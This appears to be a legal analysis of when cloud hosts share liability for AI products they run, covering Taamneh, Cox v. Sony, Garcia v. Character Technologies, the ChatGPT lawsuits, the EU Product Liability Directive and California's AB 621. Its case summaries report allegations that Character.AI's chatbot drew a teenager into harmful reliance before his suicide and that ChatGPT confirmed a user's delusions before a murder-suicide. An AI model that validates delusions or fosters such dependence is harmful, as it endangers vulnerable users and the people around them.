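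The remaining argument concerns speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. A careful bookseller would have sold only books he had inspected, so customers would have lost access to lawful books too. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology consider an access provider even further removed from the wrongdoing than a bookseller, and compare it to the trucking company that delivers the books. An access provider's remedy can also harm more people. If it closes a hospital's account because one patient pirated a film, everyone in the building loses the connection. Marlpit's host could do similar damage by cutting off the reseller that rents machines to Marlpit, because the reseller's other customers would also go offline.

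The speech argument supports requiring knowledge better than requiring intent. The ordinance in *Smith* failed because it punished booksellers who did not know what their books contained. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology say the usual question in such cases is whether the intermediary knew that the specific speech was unlawful when it helped to spread it. In an earlier case about Twitter, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, argued for liability only where a platform has actual knowledge that a particular post substantially assists a terrorist act. These precedents offer little protection to a host that has examined Marlpit's output and knows that it is illegal. To protect that host, supporters of an intent rule have to rely on the first argument, that someone who sells a general-purpose service is not responsible for what buyers do with it.

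### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people and injured 79 at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh*. American relatives of one of the dead sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal statute that lets victims sue anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" an act of international terrorism. The family argued that the companies knew how important their platforms were to ISIS and failed to keep its material off them (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*).

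Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 ruling against a woman who kept the accounts for a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. Under *Halberstam*, a claimant has to show that someone committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in a wider wrongful enterprise, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether the help was substantial, courts consider:

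- the nature of the wrongful act
- the amount of help
- whether the defendant was present
- the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer
- the defendant's state of mind
- how long the help lasted

In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas reduced the framework to "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. The defendant must also have helped with the specific wrong, which here was the nightclub attack rather than ISIS's activities in general.

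The companies were not liable under this test mainly because they had treated ISIS like any other user. Anyone could open an account without screening, and the algorithms recommended ISIS videos to some users in the same way they recommended cookery videos to others. The Court called the companies' relationship with ISIS "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The remaining complaint was that they had failed to remove ISIS, and the Court required a strong showing of both assistance and a guilty state of mind to impose liability for a mere failure to act. Thomas observed that bad actors also use cell phones and email, and he did not think a phone company becomes culpable by serving the public.

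A company that gives a wrongdoer special treatment has a weaker defence. Transnational Litigation Blog contrasts social media companies with banks, which know much more about their customers. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed victims of rocket attacks to sue a Lebanese bank for aiding and abetting, and a court could still reach that result after *Taamneh*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that other allegations and records might lead to different conclusions. A cloud customer who signs up on a web page with a credit card resembles a Twitter user, while one who spends months negotiating a contract with the host's sales staff and engineers is more like a bank's client.

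### *Cox v. Sony*

The facts of *Cox*, which Ochoa (2026) recounts in full in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, were much worse for the defendant. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of infringement. Their agent had found the internet addresses of Cox subscribers who were sharing music through BitTorrent, which lets users exchange files directly with one another. Cox's thirteen-step policy began with polite warnings and ended with closing the account. Over those two years it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

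In an earlier case, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, had held that Cox could not use the copyright safe harbour because it had not reasonably carried out a policy against repeat infringers. In the labels' case, a jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, about $1 billion in total.

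In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected the finding of vicarious liability. Subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox did not profit directly from the piracy. But the court upheld the finding of contributory infringement, because Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular accounts and kept serving them to protect its revenue. The court ordered a new trial on damages.

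On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox. Thomas's opinion for seven justices held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove in only two ways.

One way to show intent is to show inducement, or actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. The Court's example was *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which distributors of file-sharing software had marketed it to former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that had shut down because it could not comply with a court order. The other way is to show that the service is "tailored to infringement", which the Court defined as not being capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" noninfringing uses, a definition from the 1984 *Sony* case about Betamax video recorders. Analog could not find the phrase "tailored to infringement" in either precedent.

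Cox had done neither. It sold internet access, which has many lawful uses, and it had discouraged piracy, though half-heartedly, with warnings and suspensions. Knowing that particular subscribers would probably infringe again did not amount to intent.

Both routes to liability existed before, but as Ochoa explains, they are now the only ones. For more than 50 years, lower courts had also imposed liability on anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, and Thomas set that test aside without discussing its history. Ochoa's best criticism is that the Court ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony's relationship with a buyer ended when it sold the video recorder, whereas an access provider has a continuing relationship with each subscriber. The dispute was about whether the provider must end that relationship once it learns what a particular subscriber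 is doing. The criticism applies at least as strongly to a cloud host, which bills its customers every month and can switch off their machines at any time.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept a third route to liability, aiding and abetting. Under it, a court could infer intent if a provider acted knowing that infringement was substantially certain to follow. She thought the labels failed even this test. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone was likely to use the connection for piracy again, but not whether that person was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold access to regional providers, whose thousands of customers it knew even less about.

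Her main objection to the majority's rule is that a provider is not liable even if it sells a connection to a company that it knows runs a website containing nothing but pirated material (quoted in a summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision). That provider's position is close to a cloud host's. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a qualified defence of the decision, law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) accept that a provider would escape liability even if a customer announced a plan to pirate. They reply that the same is true of the local power company and of a shop that sells network cables, and that no court could administer a different rule. The comparison works well for a host that rents out standard machines through a web page, but less well for one whose engineers spend months fitting the machines to a project they understand, which power companies rarely do.

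### What *Cox* does not cover

*Cox* applies only to federal copyright claims, not to claims for invasion of privacy, defamation, negligence or trademark infringement, or to claims under a state statute on sexual images. It therefore has no direct bearing on the classmate's case unless she owns the copyright in the photograph. She could try a negligence claim, as the plaintiff did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and negligence does not require intent.

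*Taamneh* also interprets a single statute, but it may influence other fields more easily because the Court took its test from the general common law of aiding and abetting. Lawyers will still cite both *Taamneh* and *Cox* in disputes about harms other than terrorism and piracy. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2025), an American campaign group, filed a brief on Sony's side of *Cox* and argued against any automatic rule that frees internet platforms from secondary liability in every context where they facilitate known wrongdoing.

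Vicarious liability for copyright infringement is also unchanged, because the justices declined to review that part of the case. Ochoa notes that most courts find enough control if the defendant can end the service, which a cloud host can do. The host has a better defence on whether it profits from the infringement. If Marlpit pays the same hourly rate whether its users make headshots or infringing copies of a photographer's work, the host resembles Cox, which charged a flat fee. A host that took a percentage of Marlpit's sales would have a weaker defence.

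Requiring intent for damages may not stop courts from issuing orders against hosts. CCIA complains about *DISH Network v. Kumar* (2022), in which a New York federal court permanently barred outside companies, including data centres and cloud storage services, from providing services used in connection with the activities it had prohibited.

### Earlier rulings on web hosts and network services

The most important ruling against a web host was *Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc Solutions* (2011). Akanoc, a California company, rented servers to websites that sold counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods, and the sites stayed online despite Louis Vuitton's repeated letters. The Ninth Circuit upheld Akanoc's liability for contributory infringement of trademarks and copyrights. The final award was $10.5 million for the trademarks and $300,000 for the copyrights.

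The copyright part would be hard to defend today. Akanoc's servers could hold any website, so they were not tailored to infringement, and ignoring letters is not inducement. The trademark part still has a basis in law. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa points out that the Court rejected almost the same standard for copyright in *Cox*, and he expects trademark defendants to challenge *Inwood*. Until a court accepts that challenge, a cloud host faces more legal risk from customers who infringe trademarks than from customers who infringe copyrights.

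Rulings in favour of intermediaries mostly still hold under *Cox*, but their justification is simpler. In *Mon Cheri Bridals v. Cloudflare* (2021), wedding-dress makers sued the content delivery network because it served websites that had copied their photographs. The judge found that Cloudflare had not materially contributed to the infringement, since the pictures would have stayed on the sites' servers whatever it did. Under *Cox*, he could have reached the same result without studying how Cloudflare's network works. That might have saved the company a good deal of time, since he ruled more than two years after refusing to dismiss the case, according to CCIA.

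*ALS Scan v. Steadfast Networks* (2020) is closer to the situation of Marlpit's host. Steadfast provided servers to the owner of an image-sharing site, and the site's users uploaded the infringing pictures, so Steadfast was two steps removed from the infringement. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Steadfast because the company had taken simple measures by forwarding the notices to its customer, who removed the pictures. After *Cox*, a host in this position should win a contributory infringement claim even if it ignores the notices.

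The "simple measures" test, which the Ninth Circuit applied to computer system operators in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), is difficult to reconcile with *Cox*. In April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a Fifth Circuit ruling against Grande, another internet access provider, and told that court to reconsider the case. Lower courts may not all apply *Cox* literally, however. Ochoa reports that one has already distinguished it on grounds he considers tenuous. The early rulings discussed in Mondaq's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* came on motions to dismiss, where judges assume the claimant's allegations are true, so the rulings are weak evidence of who would win at trial.

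### GPUs for anyone, and a cluster for one customer

A general GPU rental easily passes the "tailored" test because the machines that run Marlpit's image model could run almost anything else, and the test depends on what a service can do, not on how most customers use it. The software in *Grokster* also had lawful uses, but its distributors lost because they had encouraged piracy. A host that advertised its GPUs as the best place to copy Hollywood films would have the same problem.

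Suppose a host assembles 20,000 chips to an AI developer's specification, with the network and storage arranged for one training run. The developer trains its model on pirated novels, and a court holds that this copying is infringement. The host has tailored the cluster in the everyday sense, but not in the Court's sense, because the same machines could train a model on licensed novels or run a climate simulation. Those are substantial noninfringing uses, even if the cluster's only customer never puts it to one. On a literal reading of *Cox*, the host would escape contributory liability even if it knew the novels were pirated.

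The result could change if the host supplies more than machines. If its engineers wrote software to download books from a pirate library and remove the copyright notices, a court might treat that software as a separate service and ask what other uses it has. The Court in *Cox* did not explain how to decide where one service ends and another begins. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), considers AI companies exposed if they promote infringing uses or build workflows specifically for unauthorised copying. The firm expects claimants to look for evidence of intent in product design, marketing and internal messages. A host's staff are likely to write many such messages about a large custom contract but almost none about machines rented by credit card.

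A host that builds a cluster for one customer is also in a weaker position under the other intent tests. According to Conventus Law's *US SCOTUS Rejects Claims That Twitter, Google and Others Aided and Abetted*, *Taamneh* makes it relevant whether a business adapts its activity to particular customers or treats them all in much the same way. A host that builds to order adapts its activity, so it could no longer describe itself as a bystander serving the public. That alone would not make it liable, since adapting a cluster to a customer's workload is normal and the claimant would still have to show that the host consciously helped with a specific wrong.

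Sotomayor's approach would be even riskier for the host of a one-customer cluster. Cox could not tell which member of a household was pirating, but this host knows who its customer is. If it also knew that the training data was pirated, a court could reasonably find that it knew infringement was substantially certain. Marlpit's host would be safer on this point, because Marlpit has thousands of end users and most of them want a headshot.

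### Whether hosts still have a reason to act on notices

The main objection to the intent rule is that it makes complaints pointless. An intermediary that cannot be liable without intent has little need for the copyright safe harbour, so it has little reason to meet its conditions. Sotomayor wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence".

Thomas answered that the 1998 statute created defences, not duties. Cotropia and Gibson add that when Congress acted, some courts were suggesting that websites could be liable for users' infringements they knew nothing about. The safe harbours, they argue, protected providers while judges worked out the proper standard. On this account, *Cox* supplies the standard that Congress was waiting for. This is a good answer to the claim that the Court misread the statute, but the practical worry remains that a provider that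 no longer needs a defence may stop doing what the defence requires.

Ochoa dislikes the decision in *Cox*, but he expects hosts to keep removing material because they face risks that access providers do not. A host that stores and displays an infringing file may be liable for direct infringement, on the theory that the host itself is displaying the file. Neither direct nor vicarious liability requires knowledge or intent, so *Cox* is no defence to either. The safe harbour is a defence to both, which gives an ordinary web host a strong reason to keep removing material. Cotropia and Gibson are less certain about hosting platforms in general, and note that such a company can now argue that it lacked intent even after receiving a specific notice.

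This reply is weaker for a company that rents out GPUs. Such a company does not usually display its customers' pictures to anyone, so its risk of direct liability is smaller. The safe harbour is also less useful to the company because it does not seem to cover generating pictures. Marlpit's host might reasonably conclude that, at least for copyright, complying with notices costs money and gives it very little protection.

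Congress could restore the incentive. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that legislators could define contributory infringement in the statute or make some of the safe-harbour conditions mandatory. They could first investigate whether providers are abandoning those conditions, it adds. Ochoa doubts that Congress could agree on a bill that satisfies the major interest groups. Without new legislation, a photographer who writes to Marlpit's host about a copied portrait depends largely on the host's goodwill and terms of service.

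## The view that a host should share liability for AI products it helps to build or run

Under an intent rule, an injured person gets nothing if the company that caused the harm has no money and its host meant no harm. Supporters of shared liability want a host that contributed to the product to pay part of the damages. They want the injured person to be compensated, and they expect that the risk of having to pay will lead hosts to ask what their customers are building and insist on precautions.

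### Gatekeepers

The argument about precautions is older than the web. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used that word for people who can stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who will not certify false accounts. He thought gatekeeper liability made sense only under four conditions:

- Penalties that the law can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter serious misconduct.
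- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
- Legal rules can lead the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Marlpit's host meets the conditions about penalties and motives fairly easily. Marlpit has five employees and almost no hardware, so it has little to lose in a lawsuit, and the host collects its rent whether or not somebody's classmate gets hurt. The conditions about prevention and detection are harder to meet, because Marlpit could rent GPUs from another company next week, and a host that rents out raw machines may find it expensive to learn what runs on them. A host that runs the model itself is a more promising gatekeeper because it already receives every request.

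Lichtman and Posner (2006) argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* that internet access providers should share liability, mainly with computer viruses and worms in mind. The people who write malicious code are hard to find, and few could pay for the damage if caught. An access provider can notice strange traffic, disconnect an infected machine or require subscribers to install protective software. Lichtman and Posner added that liability could be useful even where a provider cannot detect a particular attack, because the price of access would then reflect the harm that subscribers cause. They recognised that providers might respond by turning away some subscribers, but did not think this justified complete immunity.

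### A developer that cannot pay for the harm it causes

A small calculation shows both the appeal of this argument and its main weakness. Suppose an AI developer has $10 million in assets, and its product has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. Spending $1 million a year on testing and monitoring would cut that chance to 0.5%. Assume also that courts always hold the developer liable, so only its lack of money can prevent full payment.

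| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together ($100 million at risk) | $2 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| The developer alone ($10 million at risk) | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| A host that pays what the developer cannot ($90 million at risk) | $1.8 million | $450,000 | $1.35 million |

The precaution is worth taking, since it costs $1 million and prevents $1.5 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $150,000, and it decides not to spend the $1 million. It would need about $67 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself. A larger damages award would not change its decision, because it already cannot pay the existing one in full.

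Suppose the law makes the host pay the remaining $90 million. The precaution then saves the host $1.35 million a year, which is more than it costs, so the host has good reason to require it in the contract. Shared liability thus leads to a precaution that the developer's liability alone could not bring about.

The result changes once the host weighs its expected loss against its profit. Even after the developer takes the precaution, the host faces an expected loss of $450,000. If its profit from this developer is $50,000 a year, its cheapest response is to close the account.

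The host could instead raise its price by $450,000, which would preserve its profit. The developer would then pay $1 million for the precaution, $450,000 to the host and $50,000 in expected losses of its own, for a total of $1.5 million. That equals the product's total cost to everyone in precautions and remaining harm, so a developer that earns more than this can stay in business, as it should. But a developer that collects only a small part of the value it creates may not earn enough. Suppose its product is worth $5 million a year to society after running costs, but brings in only $1.2 million because most people use it free. The developer cannot afford the new price, and neither company has a reason to keep the product going. When it closes, society loses $3.5 million a year in net benefits.

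Hamdani (2002) had described this imbalance in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, four years before Lichtman and Posner's article. An intermediary that answers for its customers bears the cost of their wrongs but receives only a small share of the benefit from their lawful activity, so it will turn away people whom society would want it to serve. The smaller its profit on each customer, the less risk it will tolerate. This problem is serious for a host with thousands of small accounts but much less so for one with a few enormous contracts, which has enough profit to absorb some risk and the bargaining power to demand precautions.

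The argument so far assumes that the host can tell whether a developer took the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge every developer for the 2% risk, which adds $1.8 million to the bill. A careful developer then pays the same surcharge as a careless one, so spending the extra $1 million on the precaution doesn't lower its bill. Liability then drives developers away without making the remaining ones safer.

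A negligence rule is gentler on the host, which would pay only if it failed to require a reasonable precaution. A host that required the precaution and checked that it was taken would owe nothing and could keep the customer, as long as courts judged its conduct correctly. If there is more than about an 11% chance that a court will wrongly blame a careful host after an accident, the expected cost again exceeds $50,000, before lawyers' fees.

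Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance instead of holding the host liable. Insurers have the same difficulty checking precautions, but they earn money by taking on risk and have no reason to drop a customer who pays the right premium. Insurance would not save the free product in the example, because its developer still could not afford the full $1.5 million.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

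In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida provisionally accepted a form of shared liability. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and other people. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. All of them asked the judge to dismiss the case, and in deciding that request the judge had to take the complaint's allegations as true.

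According to the complaint, the founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model designed for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left in November to start their own company, and in May 2023 it became a Google Cloud customer. Google supplied the chips that powered the company's model and received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. In August 2024, after Setzer's death, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's technology and brought both founders back.

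Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that being an investor and supplier did not make it an accomplice. On 21 May 2025 the judge let two theories against it go forward.

The first claim was that Google had made a component of a defective product. Florida law recognises two versions of this claim. A supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm, as when a tyre bursts. Even if the component is sound, the supplier can also be liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

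Garcia had to identify a component that Google had supplied. Her claim would have failed if she meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to work that Google had published. The judge compared that version of the claim to a case in which generic drug makers chose to copy a brand-name company's label, which did not make the brand-name company a component supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app's underlying model had been "invented and initially built at Google", which was enough to allege a component. She alleged that the model's humanlike manner was a defect because it encouraged a boy to read too much into its words.

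Garcia relied on the cloud contract to show that Google took part in the integration. She alleged that Google's computing, including its chips, was necessary to build and maintain the app. The judge accepted this as evidence of substantial participation.

This is the least convincing step in the order. No language model runs without chips, so if necessity were enough, every AI developer's host would count as participating in the design of its product. The judge herself cited a case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker and still had not substantially participated in integrating them. That work seems closer to product design than renting out processors does. The order mentions Google's "considerable level of involvement", but does not explain what Google's cloud staff did to shape how the chatbot behaved.

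### Aiding and abetting, and what Google allegedly knew

Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She needed to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, and that Google knew about it and gave substantial assistance.

Liability requires actual knowledge. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited cases in which banks did not meet this standard merely by overlooking suspicious activity in a customer's account. In a contrasting case, a Wells Fargo investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was happening. The judge considered Google's situation closer to Wells Fargo's because Google employees had allegedly studied the dangers of the company's language models, including users' tendency to attribute intentions and responsibility to a machine that produces fluent text. If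 the allegations were true, a court could plausibly infer that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

The inference has a gap because Google's staff had studied LaMDA, while Character.AI was a later product from another company. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that the judge could not yet consider what Google did about the problem after 2021, or how Character Technologies changed the model. If Google reasonably believed that someone had dealt with the danger, it did not know that the product was defective. Evidence on this point could have changed the result before trial.

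On assistance, the judge distinguished *Taamneh*, in which Twitter escaped liability partly because it served terrorists on the same terms as everyone else. She reasoned that Google's services were available only to "highly sophisticated parties" and that Google had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. She also noted how much help Google allegedly gave, how long it lasted and how close the two companies were. Goldman thinks the evidence might have shown something different, on this point as on knowledge.

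### Separating the chips from the technology

Google was accused of supplying both technology and computing. The technology was the component in the product claim, and Google's history with it was the basis for its alleged knowledge. The computing was cited as evidence that Google took part in designing the product and helped distribute it.

A host that rents chips to a developer it has never worked with is therefore in a much stronger position than Google was. It has contributed no model, and there is no internal research showing that it knew what was wrong with the developer's model. A claimant would have to argue that the computing was itself the component, which the order did not decide. For aiding and abetting, she could still point to the host's assistance but would need other proof of its knowledge, such as a detailed warning from a victim.

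Under the order, a company that supplies a model but no computing could still face a claim that its component was defective. Goldman worries that anyone who supplies a language model for another company's product could become strictly liable for whatever follows, and that developers would respond by withholding their models from other companies. He says he is not a product liability specialist, and the claimant would still have to prove a defect or substantial participation. But his concern about small companies fits Hamdani's argument, since a model supplier that earns little from each of them has little reason to accept the risk.

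In the same order, the judge treated Character.AI as a product where the complaint concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where it concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. Without that ruling, there would have been no product for Google to supply a component to. The judge also treated the defendants as a group when she ruled on the duty of care, which she based on the release of the app and control over its risks. A company that only rents out machines could reasonably object that it did not release the app or control how it talked to children.

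### The industry's reply and the settlement

Google asked for permission to appeal before trial. Two trade associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported it in a brief that focused on the cloud contract. They argued that Google had sold a general service available to many businesses, and that the supposed customisation was only Character Technologies choosing and configuring tools from a public catalogue, as any business customer does. If that counts as substantial assistance, they wrote, Microsoft Azure and Oracle face the same risk, as do companies that deliver web pages, process payments or send text messages for other businesses.

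NetChoice and Chamber of Progress respond well to the idea that configuration turns a supplier into an accomplice. Choosing the number of GPUs and the size of a disk is customisation only in the sense that choosing options for any standard product is. They respond less well to the whole case against Google, because they do not discuss the research from which Google allegedly learned that the technology was dangerous. A payment company that processes an app's subscriptions has no comparable history with the app's model.

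The judge refused the early appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if Google won its point, and that an appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to decide that point. Early appeals are meant for questions of law that a court can settle without examining the facts. Whether a cloud service is general or tailored is largely a question of fact.

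No court answered the question, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The companies also agreed to settle related suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that they disclosed no terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability.

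The order therefore concerns what a claimant may try to prove. It does not bind other courts, and nobody tested the allegations about Google's chips or its knowledge at trial. Claimants can still cite it to argue that a close relationship takes a cloud host outside *Taamneh*, and a host negotiating a large AI contract has to consider that another judge may agree.

### The claims against Microsoft

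Microsoft faces a different theory in the lawsuits over ChatGPT. In December 2025 First County Bank, acting for the estate of 83-year-old Suzanne Adams, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and unnamed employees and investors. Adams's son had killed her and then himself in August 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), the bank alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions for months, including a belief that his mother's printer was a surveillance device.

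The complaint describes Microsoft as a partner in the product's release. Fortune (2025) reports the allegation that Microsoft approved a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". Carrier Management (2025) quotes a further allegation that the company profited from an unsafe model that it "endorsed and helped bring to market". In its published safety document for the model, GPT-4o, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for their partnership on safe deployment.

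That acknowledgement shows that Microsoft staff had some part in the release, but not that Microsoft could have stopped it or that anyone there knew OpenAI had cut the testing short. If the bank can prove both, its case will be stronger than one based on cloud services, because approving a product is a decision about that product and supplying computing usually is not. But a victory on those facts would do little to settle whether a host that had no vote on the release should be liable.

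The bank's suit is now part of a much larger group. In February 2026 a California judge combined twelve cases in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused any challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. The seven claimants who requested the combination had sued OpenAI companies and Altman, but not Microsoft, and the bank had opposed being grouped with them. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August the judge approved a leadership team for the claimants. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes the combined litigation as directed at both OpenAI and Microsoft, though this does not mean that every claimant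 has sued Microsoft.

The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties still disagreed over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. A ruling for OpenAI would also help Microsoft defend against the product claims, though the bank has alleged negligence too.

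Each company's knowledge may matter as much as its conduct. The son's estate has brought a separate federal case against OpenAI, and in April a judge declined to pause it for the state proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports one of his reasons, which was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks a defendant knew about, and the risk that a user will hurt himself may differ from the risk that he will hurt someone else. On that reasoning, evidence that Microsoft knew about the dangers to users might not be enough for the mother's estate, because her son was the one using ChatGPT.

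### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

European legislators have settled by statute some questions that American courts are still debating. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. An AI service that was already running may come under the new rules after a substantial modification, which can include a software update. Each member state has to write the new directive into its own law.

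Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered. Software counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, so a developer could not avoid the directive by arguing that its chatbot is a service.

A component can be physical or digital, and it can also be a "related service", which the directive defines as a digital service that is connected to a product and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The legislators' examples include the live traffic data in a navigation system. They exclude internet access because it is not part of a product within the manufacturer's control.

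Rented computing fits the definition well, since it is a digital service and Marlpit's picture tool would stop working as soon as the host switched off the GPUs. The host would argue that it resembles an internet access provider, which also supplies something indispensable that the customer does not run. The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer chooses its cloud host but not each user's home access provider, and under the directive a manufacturer can exercise control by authorising another company to connect a component. A court could plausibly rule either way, and the EU's Court of Justice has not had occasion to decide the question.

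Winning that argument would not help most claimants much, because the component itself must be defective and must make the product defective. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to read heart scans, and a fault in the host's machines corrupts the calculations so that the tool misses a heart attack. The patient could argue that the rented computing was a defective component. Marlpit's host is in a different position because its machines ran Marlpit's software correctly. The directive also protects the maker of a component if the fault in the finished product comes from that product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. It has no direct equivalent of the American rule that can make the supplier of a sound component liable for helping to integrate it.

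A managed model service is easier to classify. The model is software, and the host that developed it is a manufacturer. If a business builds a defective model into its own product, the injured person can claim against both companies and recover the full amount from either. A clause in the host's terms of service cannot remove this liability. A host that pays may seek a contribution from its customer, but if the customer has only $10 million, the host bears the rest. The directive thus gives these hosts the incentive in the worked example, along with the temptation to drop small customers.

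The directive does not apply to free and open-source software, including AI models, developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If Marlpit downloaded such a model and built it into a commercial website, Marlpit would be liable as the manufacturer for a defect in the model, but the model's developer would not. The injured person could then claim only against Marlpit, which has five employees and perhaps no insurance.

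The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes. Invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. The classmate could claim if the pictures caused a recognised psychological illness, but not for the humiliation of having strangers see them.

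## The view that a host should answer once it has been told of the harm

Under notice-based liability, a host is not liable until someone tells it about a specific harm, and it can then avoid liability by acting. It does not have to monitor its customers or guess which of them are dangerous. This approach falls between an intent rule, which would let Marlpit's host keep serving a business it knew to be abusive, and a shared-liability rule, which might make the host pay for harm it never heard about.

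The case for the rule is easiest to make against a host that keeps serving a plainly unlawful business. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill AB 621, compares such a company to a hotel. California already holds hotels liable for knowingly allowing human trafficking on their premises. A hotel manager need not search every room, but cannot keep renting one to a trafficker after learning of the trafficking. The comparison is less exact for a host that rents out only raw machines, because it may have no similar way to check what a customer is doing.

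San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sponsored AB 621 after suing the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024. One operator, Briver, accepted a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). But many operators are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), Chiu complains that existing law did not reach the companies that keep these sites running and profit from them. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that some intermediaries had helped the city voluntarily, so the bill's practical target is the company that ignores a complaint.

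### AB 621 step by step

AB 621, set out in the California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It builds on a 2019 law that lets people sue over realistic fake pictures showing them nude or in sexual acts. A defendant is liable for creating such a picture and intentionally making it available to the public if they know or should know that the person shown did not consent or was a minor. AB 621 extends liability to anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" this conduct. Recklessness is a lower standard than the conscious participation that the Supreme Court required in *Taamneh*.

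The new rule for hosts depends on the definition of a "deepfake pornography service", which is a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create digitized sexually explicit material. The bill originally covered any service that created such material, which could have included a general image generator with a weak filter. An amendment in March 2025 added the words "primary purpose" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Deepfake pornography*, 2025).

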